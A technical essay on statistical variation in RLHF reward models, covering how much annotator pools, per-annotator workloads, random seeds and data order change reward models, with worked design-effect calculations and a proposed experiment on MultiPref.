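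Suppose ρ is 0.02, meaning that the chance of choosing the response with bullet points varies between annotators with a standard deviation of about six percentage points. If 40 annotators produce 10,000 labels, each gives 250 labels (m = 250) and the design effect is 5.98, so the labels carry as much information as about 1,700 independent ones. With 400 annotators, m is 25 and the design effect is 1.48, so the labels are equivalent to about 6,800 independent ones.

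The same formula applies to any source of chance that several runs share, including seeds. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), five language models ran on each of nine seeds, and the seed also determined the topic. Results with the same seed had a correlation of 0.69, so the 45 runs were equivalent to only 12 independent runs.

The value of 0.02 for ρ is an assumption. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that nobody has directly measured this kind of correlation among RLHF annotators. They expect that annotators who share a vendor and region and work on similar material may also resemble each other, which would further reduce the information in their votes. With 40 annotators, the design effect is 2.2 if ρ is 0.005 and 13.5 if ρ is 0.05. ρ probably also varies by feature and is higher for matters of taste than for factual errors.

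Existing data could help estimate the effect of the assignment if the records show who judged which items. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) takes a similar approach to people's choices between AI-written stories, fitting a logistic model with a random term for each pair of stories and another for each annotator. When the analysis resamples only the pairs, people prefer GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's in at least 99.9% of resamples. That preference is no longer statistically significant in the logistic model, which also accounts for differences between annotators.

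If a feature matters in every comparison, reassigning items among the same 40 people with the same workloads doesn't change their average taste for that feature. Of the design effect of 5.98, 1 − ρ = 0.98 remains under such a reshuffle, and the other mρ = 5.00 arises only when a new pool of annotators is drawn.

On a rare topic, the effect of the assignment depends on how many people share the work. If 40 people share 200 comparisons, each judges about five, so no one's taste has much influence. If one person judges all 200, reshuffling the assignment has nearly the same effect as hiring someone new. The table applies the linear formula to these cases, with p(1 − p) = 0.2 and ρ = 0.02.

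| Comparisons in which the feature matters | Who judges them | Redraw | Variance multiplied by | Standard deviation of the weight, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 people | same pool | 0.98 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 40 people | new pool | 5.98 | 0.055 |
| 10,000 | 400 people | new pool | 1.48 | 0.027 |
| 200 | spread over 40 people | same pool | about 1 | 0.16 |
| 200 | spread over 40 people | new pool | about 1.1 | 0.17 |
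| 200 | one person | same or new pool | about 5 | 0.35 |

Assigning annotators to particular topics probably makes individual judgments more accurate, but it also means that fewer people determine the labels on each topic. MultiPref matches its expert annotators to prompts in their field. For *DialFork* (2026), a dataset about chatbots that depart from a set procedure, 31 volunteers checked between 5 and 60 conversations each, and most of them worked on a single task so that they had to learn only one workflow.

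A developer who wants to measure both effects can hire several pools of annotators, make several assignments within each pool, and train with several seeds for every assignment. The variance between pools then shows how much variation comes from hiring different people, and the variance between assignments within a pool shows how much comes from reshuffling items among the same people.

Resampling the votes of one pool cannot replace this experiment. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) examined four million judgments of facial expressions, made by separate pools in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur using the same videos, platform and form. For sadness, annotators agreed almost as well with people in another city as with people in their own. For contentment, kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but about zero between the two. Either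 pool alone would have seemed fairly reliable, and error bars calculated from its votes would have missed the difference. Pools on three continents are an extreme case, though, and two pools that one vendor hires in successive months should be much more alike. Judging faces is also a different task from comparing chatbot answers.

### How much work does each annotator do?

The design effect depends on the number of labels per person, which varies widely between datasets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries, and lists figures for two older datasets. For MultiPref, *ResponseRank* reports a pool of 227 annotators, while *Diverging Preferences* counts 189, with about 225 examples each. *Diverging Preferences* also estimates that about 1,000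 people worked on HelpSteer2. The last column of the table below again assumes that ρ is 0.02 and that everyone on a project did the same amount of work.

| Dataset | Annotators | Average labels per annotator | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 18 | 1.3 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 65 | 2.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 1,000 | about 75 | 2.5 |
| MultiPref | 227 | 184 | 4.7 |
| hh-rlhf | 115 | 1,473 | 30 |

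By this measure, hh-rlhf is the most exposed to its annotators' tastes, although it has more than six times as many comparisons as PRISM. At a design effect of 30, its 169,352 comparisons would be equivalent to about 5,600 independent ones for estimating a general taste. PRISM's 27,172, with a much lower design effect, would be equivalent to about 20,000. The larger dataset could still be much better on rare topics if many different people judged each topic.

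Equal workloads are also unrealistic. The median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations, or 67 comparisons, but one person completed 249 conversations. When workloads differ, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared workloads divided by the total number of labels. The busiest annotator completed almost ten times as many conversations as the median annotator, and so adds about 90 times as much to this part of the variance. Capping the number of comparisons per person would limit how much any one annotator adds.

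Skywork's reward models relied on an even smaller team. Liu and colleagues report that fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, an average of roughly 4,000 or more each. The formula would then give a design effect of at least 80, but it doesn't fit this project well. The annotators followed a detailed protocol and prioritized pairs with a clear answer, so their votes may have depended less on taste. Most of the training labels also came from language models, which used similar human-labeled pairs as examples. An annotator's habits could therefore influence labels on comparisons the annotator never saw.

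The best evidence on what happens when researchers keep track of individual annotators comes from evaluation. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated a comparison between a model that matches human ratings and a slightly worse copy with some responses randomly altered, to find how many ratings a researcher would need to tell the two apart. One version of the simulation drew annotators separately for each item, as if nobody rated more than one, while the other kept track of annotators across items.

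Keeping track of individual annotators made the evidence weaker. For DICES, a dataset in which 123 people all rated the same 350 conversations for safety, the p-value for a difference in accuracy at 5,000 ratings rose from 0.019 to 0.045. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.) When the simulation measured average error instead of accuracy, the best number of annotators per item rose from 40 to 100, the highest number that Pandita and colleagues tried. In a dataset of social media comments, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, the best number of annotators per item rose from 9 to 20, and the number of ratings required rose from 500 to 1,000.

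The number of annotators did not rise for every measure. For accuracy, it stayed at 40 per item in DICES and at one per item for the comments, although the comments then needed 2,500 ratings in total instead of 500. Pandita and colleagues studied the evaluation of finished models and did not train any models on the ratings. Repeated votes by the same people should also make training data less informative, but a stable reward model may require quite a different number of annotators.

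## How much do reward models differ when the labels stay the same?

Retraining a reward model with a new seed changes it even when the labels stay the same, because the seed affects the data order and the final layer's starting weights. The rest of the network starts with the same weights in every run. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), for example, uses Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 27B for this part. When a developer retrains on labels from other annotators, the new seed therefore causes part of the change, and an effect of the annotators has to be larger than the variation between seeds to be detected.

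### Ten scores for the same response

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, scored the same responses on a scale from 1 to 20 with ten reward models that had identical training data and settings. Across the ten models, they computed the variance of each response's score and the variance of the gap between the scores of an accepted and a rejected response. The table shows the results in the paper's 2026 version for four parts of RewardBench, a test set for reward models.

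| Part of RewardBench | Accepted response's score: median variance | Gap: median variance | Accepted response's score: mean variance | Gap: mean variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-hard | 4.53 | 0.24 | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 | 4.71 | 0.09 |

Most of the variance of 4, which is a standard deviation of two points, has no effect on preferences. Suppose one model scores two responses 12 and 10, and another scores them 7 and 5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, both predict that people prefer the first response with probability σ(2), or 88%. The best policy is also the same for both, because the extra five points cancel.

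Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that training does not remove such offsets, even ones that differ from prompt to prompt. They wanted to take the median or minimum score of several reward models, which is meaningless if each model has its own offset. They therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison toward zero.

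The gap between the two responses' scores matters most. If the ten models' errors on the two responses were unrelated and equally large, the gap's mean variance would be twice that of a single score, or 8.4 on chat and 9.4 on reasoning. The actual values of 2.37 and 0.09 imply that the errors have a correlation of about 0.72 on chat and 0.99 on reasoning. This means a model that scores one response unusually high tends to score the other unusually high too.

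The remaining variance is more likely to change a model's preference when the average gap is small. For the median chat pair, the gap has a standard deviation of 1.17 points. If the ten gaps followed a normal distribution, about a fifth of such models would prefer the rejected response at an average gap of one point, and almost none would at five points.

The ten models also have far more in common than ten separately trained models would. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one complete reward model, based on Gemma-2B-it, on about 50,000 comparisons. They then attached nine more final layers, froze everything below, and trained the ten layers together for half a pass through the data. Each layer has 2,048 weights, so the models differ in only 20,480 weights across all ten. All ten layers trained on the same comparisons in the same order. The experiment therefore measures how much the final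 layer's starting weights matter, although one layer had already trained along with the base.

With everything else frozen, each layer is a linear reward model, so longer training would bring the ten layers closer together. Much of the variance in the gap therefore probably comes from differences in the starting weights that half a pass through the data did not remove. The starting weights also explain the large variance in single scores. The loss depends only on how the two responses' internal representations differ, so training barely changes the weights on features they share, such as the topic of the prompt.

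A full retraining could give more variance than this, since the lower layers and the data order would change too. It could also give less, if it ran closer to convergence. We can't determine which from the thousands of test pairs, because every figure in the table comes from the same ten starting points.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) also describes ten reward models whose scores differ. Its base model, data, training steps (4,125 and 2,060) and training times (51 and 7 hours) match those in the other paper. The two papers report the same experiment, so this one is not a replication.

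### Changing the order of the data

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on hh-rlhf, each with the comparisons in a different random order. For each comparison, they calculated the difference between each model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, then took the mean and standard deviation of the ten differences.

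Three of their examples show how the effect of data order varies between prompts. One prompt asks for a singer's home address, and the annotator chose the refusal. The mean reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses is 9.16, with a standard deviation of 0.99, so no plausible reordering would change which response wins. For a request to set up a running routine, both responses just ask the user a question, and the gap averages 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.22. The data order decides which response wins, but the predicted preference only moves between roughly 45% and 55%. For a question about studying efficiently, the mean gap is −5.86 and the standard deviation is 0.75. The models reliably prefer the response that the annotator rejected, even though they trained on that annotator's label.

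The standard deviation across the ten models is lowest for comparisons with a mean gap near zero and rises as the gap grows in either direction. Much of the spread therefore falls on pairs where it is unlikely to change which response wins. On some comparisons, however, the models differ far more than on most.

For about a quarter of the training comparisons, the mean gap is negative. Averaging over ten orders removes most of the effect of order, so these negative gaps mainly reflect conflicts between individual labels and what the models learned from the rest of the data. The labels themselves are a likely cause, since Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who labeled this data. They also had GPT-4 judge the validation set. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest mean gaps, 54.4%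 of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. GPT-4 is no substitute for a second annotator, but another person would probably have changed many of the labels that all ten models contradict.

Wang and colleagues describe only the order as random, so it isn't clear whether the final layer's starting weights varied too. The means and standard deviations for hh-rlhf also come from comparisons the models had trained on, so differences on new responses could be larger.

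### Equal accuracy, different winners

To measure this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. One task used the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, and another used half of a set of 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness. The last two columns of the table below show how often two reward models picked different winners from a pair of new responses.

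| Task | Parameters | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Different winner, same pretraining seed | Different winner, different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8% (0.3) | 9.6% | 18.9% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 11.4% | 22.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 14.1% | 21.9% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 66.7% (0.7) | 11.5% | 19.5% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 68.5% (0.4) | 12.6% | 19.0% |
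| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 69.2% (0.6) | 14.0% | 18.8% |

The accuracies are nearly identical, yet models that differ only in the fine-tuning seed pick different winners on 10 to 14% of pairs. When two models disagree about a pair, only one of them matches the label. If each is right on about half of these pairs, their accuracies are about equal however often they disagree. Two equally good models that disagree on 14% of pairs would typically differ in accuracy by about 1.2 points on a test set of 1,000 pairs, and by about 0.4 points on 10,000. The spread in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how many individual preferences have changed.

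Eisenstein and colleagues emphasize another reason. They measured accuracy on held-out comparisons from the dataset but disagreement on responses a policy had just written. The preference data constrain the reward models less on those responses, so models with different seeds can score them differently.

A developer who hires new annotators usually keeps the same base model, so the 10 to 14% is the relevant baseline. (A new pretraining seed also changes which text the model learns from, since pretraining did not use the whole corpus.) Suppose a developer reassigns items to annotators, trains with a new seed, and finds that the old and new reward models pick different winners on 14% of pairs. At the largest size, a new seed alone would have produced that much disagreement, so the reassignment would have added almost nothing.

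Two of Stiennon's annotators disagreed on 28% of summary comparisons, but comparing that rate with these figures doesn't show that annotators matter twice as much as seeds. One annotator's dissent changes a single label, while a reward model learns from thousands of them. Only models trained on redrawn labels can show how much of the annotators' disagreement carries over to reward models.

On both tasks, the disagreement between fine-tuning seeds rose with each increase in model size. The largest of these models has 3 billion parameters, and current reward models often have many more, so it is unclear whether the trend continues at larger sizes.

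### Starting weights or data order?

Neither of the ten-model experiments shows whether the starting weights or the data order matters more. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model with 340 million parameters, to classify text. They set the starting weights and the data order with separate seeds and ran every combination, using 25 seeds for each on three small tasks and 15 for each on a larger one, for 2,100 runs in all. Only the final layer started from random weights.

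On MRPC, a task about whether two sentences mean the same thing, results had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. It was still 5.8 on average when runs had the same starting weights, and 5.9 when they had the same data order. Dodge and colleagues conclude that starting weights and data order contribute about equally to the variation.

Most of the variance comes from particular combinations of starting weights and data order, along with anything else that varied between runs. Fixing the starting weights removes only about 10% of the variance (5.8² is 90% of 6.1²) and fixing the order removes about 6%, which leaves about 84%. For the other three tasks, the same calculation leaves roughly 70 to 85%. These shares are approximate because Dodge and colleagues averaged standard deviations rather than variances and rounded them.

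Failed runs are probably a large part of this. On the small tasks, some models never learned much beyond giving the most common answer, and neither seed alone determined which runs failed.

If labels behave like data order in this respect, using the same seed before and after a redraw won't cancel the seed's effect, because the new labels change the course of training.

Dodge and colleagues also report that some seeds are consistently better than others. One set of starting weights gave the best average on two tasks, the second best on another and the third best on the fourth. The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because they chose the best and worst seeds to compare after seeing the results. With 25 seeds there are 300 pairs, and the most extreme pair will differ noticeably by luck alone. All eight comparisons are significant at the 5% level, but only two remain significant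 after a Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs.

The standard deviation depended heavily on the size of the dataset. It was 6 to 10 points on the three small tasks, which have 2,500 to 8,600 training examples. On the largest, a film-review sentiment task with 67,000 examples, it was 0.28 points, or two to three of the 873 validation sentences. Preference datasets usually have tens of thousands of comparisons or more, and Eisenstein and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points, much closer to the result on the largest task.

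### Keeping the best seed

Keeping the best of several seeds, as Stiennon and colleagues did, can produce a substantially better model. On one of the small tasks, Dodge and colleagues' best BERT run scored 77.3, while earlier papers had reported 70.0 and 70.4 for the same model. The expected score of the best run was still rising after hundreds of attempts.

But keeping only the best run hides the variance between seeds from anyone who doesn't see the others. Suppose validation accuracy is normally distributed across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.2 points above the mean, on average. If the developer trained another ten and again kept the best, the two best runs would typically be closer in accuracy than two ordinary runs, because the best of ten has a standard deviation of only 0.47 points.

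Picking the winner by accuracy does little for anything that accuracy doesn't track. Let c be the correlation, across seeds, between overall accuracy and some other property of the reward model, such as its preference for a gentle tone in answers about grief. If both follow a normal distribution, the share of that property's variance that remains after selection is

1 − c²(1 − v)

where v is the variance of the best run's accuracy relative to that of an ordinary run, about 0.34 for ten seeds. With c = 0.2, 97% of the variance remains. The developer has a model with reliably good accuracy and an almost random draw of everything else.

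Annotators also influence which seed is selected, because the developer compares seeds on the annotators' labels. When ten seeds are nearly equal in accuracy, a few validation labels can determine which one scores highest. If a redraw of annotators includes the validation set, the developer may keep a different seed, and part of the apparent annotator effect would be a difference between seeds. Selecting seeds on fixed validation labels would avoid this.

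Rankings of reward models usually give one score per model, which may come from a lucky seed. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder successor to RewardBench in which a model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Eight of the leading models, including six trained reward models, score between 75.3 and 76.7. If scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as accuracy did for Eisenstein's largest summary models, the difference between two equally good models would have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and much of the order within this group could be luck. The seed's effect on this benchmark could be larger or smaller, because the questions are harder and the models much bigger.

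### How many runs does it take?

A standard formula gives the number of seeds needed to detect a difference Δ between two ways of training:

n = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

Here n is the number of runs for each, σ is the standard deviation across seeds, and z₁ and z₂ depend on how certain the result should be. They add up to 2.8 for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

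*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies this calculation to a standard deviation of 5 points and finds that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per configuration, and a 2-point gain about 99. For reward models, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a developer could detect a 1-point difference in accuracy between two assignments with about 10 runs each, and a half-point difference with about 40. Fewer runs might be enough with a single base model, because the 0.8 includes differences between pretraining seeds.

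The standard deviation in the formula has to come from separate training runs, because the usual error bars on a benchmark score reflect only the choice of questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points, although the number of questions implied a margin of error of 3.4. Changing the seed affected the score more than any of the data and training changes they had been trying to interpret. Two good runs and one bad one also look more like an occasional failure than a normal distribution. If so, three seeds could easily miss the problem.

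Models trained on the same labels can also get the same total score but differ on parts of a test. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, evaluates models fine-tuned on the same preference data with two seeds per method. With SimPO, which like DPO needs no reward model, both runs scored 57.2% overall, but they scored 57.0% and 55.0% on problems with four events. With KTO, which also needs no reward model, the runs scored 35.0% and 41.5% on those problems, a difference of 13 answers out of 200, but their scores were identical on problems with six events.

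Seed noise also varies between training setups, so developers can't look up a single figure for it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five sequences of training stages on three language models with three seeds each, and measured how far the resulting models agreed with the positions of the US Democratic Party. The standard deviation between seeds was about six times as large for the least stable combination of model and training sequence as for the most stable one. These were language models rather than reward models, but a developer who wants to know whether annotators matter still needs to measure seed noise in the same setup used to compare annotators.

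## How much does a reward model change when the annotators change?

Changing the annotators probably shifts a reward model's average accuracy by no more than about a percentage point, but its rankings of particular responses could change much more. No study measures the effect directly. The closest studies either change something else along with the annotators, such as the comparisons or the seed, or study something other than a reward model trained on human votes.

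### Thirty reward models from MultiPref

For *ResponseRank*, researchers trained the standard Bradley-Terry reward model 30 times on MultiPref, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They first removed comparisons with very long texts, leaving 9,846. Each run used a new seed, set aside a random 2,000 comparisons as a test set, and drew one of the four annotations for each of the rest. The test labels came from a majority vote of the annotators, so they did not depend on which annotations were drawn.

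The table shows mean scores in percent, with standard deviations across the 30 runs in parentheses.

| Share of training data | Passes through the data | MultiPref test set | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 71.0 (2.2) | 33.2 (4.8) |
| 50% | 3 | 71.2 (1.7) | 46.2 (5.4) |
| 100% | 3 | 70.9 (1.4) | 52.6 (2.7) |
| 100% | 2 | 74.2 (1.3) | 51.1 (5.5) |

Any two of these runs trained on quite different labels. MultiPref's two experts gave the same label, counting ties, on only half of the comparisons. If other pairs of annotators agree about as often, and two runs draw the same annotation a quarter of the time, their labels differ on about 38% of the training comparisons they share. About a fifth of the comparisons one run trained on were in the other's test set.

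Yet accuracy on MultiPref had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, and the choice of test comparisons explains much of that. For a model with accuracy a, a random test set of n comparisons adds a standard deviation of

√(a(1 − a)/n)

With an accuracy of 0.709 on 2,000 test comparisons, the standard error from the test set is 1.02 points. Subtracting its variance from the total leaves √(1.4² − 1.02²) = 0.96 points for the annotators, the training comparisons and the seed together. The remainder may be smaller, because the researchers dropped ties from the test set. If 1,500 comparisons were left, the test set would account for 1.17 points and everything else for 0.76.

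Eisenstein and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points from changing the random seed alone, so the annotators' contribution could be well below a point. It could also be somewhat larger than calculated, because with 30 runs the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.9 points, and drawing from only four annotations leaves out about a quarter of the variance that new annotators would cause.

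RewardBench 2 has the same questions in every run, so its standard deviation of 2.7 points comes entirely from differences between the reward models. The annotators, the training comparisons and the seed all contribute, but we can't tell from these results how much each one adds. The difference between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 3.8 points (2.7 × √2), which is larger than the 3.0 points by which the best new method in *ResponseRank* beat the standard one. By the formula for the number of runs, a developer would need about 13 runs per method to detect a 3.0-point gain.

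Training for two passes through the data instead of three doubled the standard deviation on RewardBench 2 but hardly changed it on MultiPref. The two-pass models predicted MultiPref's majority labels about equally well but differed widely on unfamiliar questions. The effect of the annotators may therefore depend on the length of training as well as the dataset.

The third pass also lowered accuracy on MultiPref by 3.3 points. One plausible reason is that with more passes, a model learns the chance details of one particular draw. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) found something similar in an image classifier trained for 200 passes on pictures that each had many human labels. The classifier's average loss against the full set of human votes was 0.50 when they drew a new label for each picture before every pass, and 0.67 when they kept each label for 50 passes.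 However, they measured average quality rather than variation between runs, and reward models make far fewer passes.

On a tenth of the data, the standard deviation on RewardBench 2 was 4.8 points. This sample had fewer annotators as well as a tenth as many comparisons, so the result can't show which reduction was responsible. The researchers kept or dropped nearly all annotators' comparisons as complete sets. With equal workloads, a tenth of the data would come from about 23 of the 227 annotators. Each remaining annotator still supplied about 35 labels, so the design effect was the same at both sizes. Under the formula, variance should therefore increase tenfold whether annotators have strong personal tastes or none. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed another sample of the same size, with three or four comparisons from each of the 227 annotators.

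With a tenth of the data, the actual variance was only about three times as high as with all of it, and it was higher still with half the data. This may be because models that have learned little have less room to differ. The models trained on a tenth of the data also took a tenth as many training steps, and their accuracy averaged 33.2%, not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

### Annotators the model has not seen

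Ouyang and colleagues tested how well a reward model predicts people whose votes it has not trained on. They divided InstructGPT's annotators into five groups with similar amounts of data, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for every group, using three seeds. Accuracy averaged 72.4% for annotators in the training groups and 69.6% for those left out. (An appendix lists the two figures in an order that suggests the reverse, but the main text is clear.)

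The gap of 2.8 points suggests that a reward model learns some preferences specific to its annotators. A single group that is unusually hard to predict can't explain the gap, since each group was left out in turn. But differences between the prompts might explain it. Most comparisons had only one label, so the groups mostly judged different comparisons. If each group worked on its own batches of similar prompts, the models would have predicted the groups they trained on better even if all the annotators had the same preferences.

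The 2.8-point difference compares each model's accuracy across two sets of people, so it also doesn't measure how much two reward models differ. A more direct measure would be how often two of the five models rank two responses to the same prompt differently, which Ouyang and colleagues did not report. Even that would probably understate the effect of hiring a new pool of annotators, because any two of the training sets share three of their four groups.

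Ouyang and colleagues also hired annotators who had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test. These new annotators preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, about as often as the original annotators did. But nobody trained a model on the new annotators' preferences, and such a model might have behaved differently.

### What average accuracy leaves out

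Retraining a reward model with a new seed can change which responses it scores higher while barely changing its accuracy, and drawing new annotators is especially likely to do this. Labels are most likely to change when annotators are closely divided, which is also when reversing a ranking lowers accuracy least. Suppose medical questions make up 5% of a test set in which one annotator labels each comparison, and 55% of annotators prefer answers with a disclaimer. A reward model that always scores the answer with the disclaimer higher matches 55% of these labels, and one that always scores the other answer higher matches 45%. The two models rank every pair of medical answers in opposite order, but if they agree on all other questions, their overall accuracy differs by half a percentage point.

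Average accuracy also combines annotators whom a model predicts well with others whom it predicts badly. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of text ratings. The algorithms were worse at predicting people who often disagreed with others, but the number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference. Most of these algorithms try to model each person separately, so a reward model that gives each response one score for everybody has even less chance of matching someone with unusual tastes. If a developer replaced annotators who often disagree with others in a test set with more typical people, measured accuracy would rise even though the reward model stayed the same.

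### Models trained on different groups of people

The effect of changing annotators should be easier to see when the old and new annotators differ systematically. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) trained separate classifiers on labels from different demographic groups. Annotators saw two similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different kinds of people, such as members of two religions, and judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one and keep the other. The classifiers learned to predict these judgments.

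Lerner and colleagues repeated the training with 20 random splits of the data and tested all the classifiers on labels from everyone. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two possible answers.

| Annotators who supplied the training labels | Balanced accuracy on everyone's labels (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Under 38 | 62.3% (± 2.0) |
| 38 and over | 56.1% (± 1.2) |
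| White | 64.2% (± 0.6) |
| Non-White | 58.3% (± 1.3) |
| Women | 62.9% (± 1.7) |
| Men | 61.6% (± 1.1) |
| Democrats | 60.8% (± 1.2) |
| Republicans | 60.8% (± 0.9) |

The differences of about six points by age and race are much larger than the MultiPref accuracies suggest, but opinions may not be the main cause. The groups supplied different amounts of data and did not all label the same comments. Classifiers trained on White annotators also predicted non-White annotators' labels more accurately (58.4%) than classifiers trained on non-White annotators did (55.6%), which suggests that the amount or consistency of the training data mattered too. The labels were also guesses about what the average American would think, because most of the older data in the study did not include annotators' own opinions.

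Lerner and colleagues collected at least ten judgments for each of 1,500 pairs of comments in this dataset, so they could have kept those pairs fixed and varied which annotators' judgments they used. But they had chosen these pairs because people disagreed about them, and classifiers trained on them alone did not clearly beat guessing.

Redrawing annotators at random mixes people from all groups, so it should usually change a model less than replacing one group with another. But *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that, on some items, differences between individuals may explain more of the disagreement than annotators' group characteristics do. If so, two pools with the same mix of ages and backgrounds could still produce different labels.

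*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) repeatedly draws random samples of people and uses each sample's preferences to choose among existing language models, without retraining any. It then measures how well the chosen model suits a wider population. Large representative samples mostly led to better outcomes than small samples or samples from a single group. Samples of 100 white Americans appeared to serve the US population better on average than representative samples of 100, but they left non-white people worse off.

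### Random changes and worst-case changes

Another approach keeps the training items fixed and calculates how far different labels could move a prediction. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) does this for linear regression on labels coded as +1 or −1. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, which makes it possible to calculate exactly which label changes would move it most. If 1% of the labels can change, 49.3% of predictions about whether someone earns more than $50,000 can flip, as can 38.7% of predictions about whether a lender approved a mortgage.

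A redraw of annotators would flip far fewer predictions than a worst-case change to the same number of labels. Meyer and colleagues pick the most damaging changes separately for each prediction, whereas in a redraw chance picks them and most of their effects cancel. Suppose 10,000 training labels all have the same weight z in a prediction, apart from the sign. Changing a label from +1 to −1 moves the prediction by 2z, so the worst 1% of changes move it by

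100 × 2z = 200z

A redraw at Stiennon's rate of disagreement changes about 2,800 labels, but they push the prediction in random directions. The resulting standard deviation is

√2,800 × 2z ≈ 106z

Redrawing every label typically moves the prediction about half as far as the worst 1% of changes. With 100,000 labels, it moves the prediction about a sixth as far, because the random changes cancel more completely. This assumes all votes are independent. If the design effect is above 1, redrawing the labels would move the prediction further.

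A redraw also can't change labels everyone agrees on. Meyer and colleagues found that limiting which labels can change protects many more predictions from flipping. No prediction was safe when any 12% of the income labels could change, but more than 60% were safe when only white people's high-income labels could change. Stronger penalties on large weights also made predictions more stable, but somewhat less accurate.

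### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have retrained a reward model on redrawn human labels while keeping the comparisons and the seed fixed. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) comes closest, but it used text classifiers. One test used 990 conversations from DICES, each judged for safety by at least 58 people. In each of five runs, Kohli drew a new set of three judgments per conversation and trained a classifier on the share of votes for each answer. The runs apparently used the same seed.

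Kohli then measured the correlation between the classifier's uncertainty about a conversation and people's disagreement about it. The correlation averaged 0.645, with a standard deviation of 0.043 between draws. The choice of annotators measurably affected the result, even with three votes per item. With only five draws, this estimate is rough, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be between 0.03 and 0.12. Kohli did not train on single votes, though preference data usually has only one vote per item.

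Kohli's main experiment, on whether one sentence follows from another, used every combination of five draws of annotators and five seeds, as needed to separate the effects of annotators and seeds. But the published standard deviations average over the draws first, so they measure variation between seeds, not between annotators. The remaining randomness can be tiny: when Kohli repeated a run with the same seed, no measure changed by as much as one part in a million.

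*EditScore* (2025) trained two reward models for image editing on the same items, one with labels from GPT-4.1 and the other with labels from GPT-5. GPT-5's own judgments were 75.5% accurate and GPT-4.1's were 70.5%, so the comparison is closer to hiring better annotators than to replacing annotators with equally qualified ones.

| Study | Same items? | Same seed? | Reward model? | Human annotators? |
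|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ResponseRank* | no | no | yes | yes |
| Ouyang and colleagues | no | three seeds | yes | yes |
| Lerner and colleagues | partly | no | no | yes |
| Kohli, on DICES | yes | apparently | no | yes |
| *EditScore* | yes | one model per annotator | yes | no |

A developer could run the missing experiment on MultiPref without collecting any new votes. They would fix one test set and one set of about 7,800 training comparisons, then create ten sets of labels, each time drawing one of the four annotations for every comparison. Training on each set of labels with the same five seeds would take 50 runs. The developer could count a tie as half a vote for each response instead of discarding it, so that every run uses the same comparisons.

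The developer would then check how often two of these models prefer different responses in new response pairs. Suppose models trained on the same labels with different seeds disagree on 12% of response pairs, and models trained on different labels with different seeds disagree on 18%. Redrawing the labels would then have increased disagreement by half, even if all 50 models were equally accurate. Reward gaps on individual topics would show where the extra disagreement comes from.

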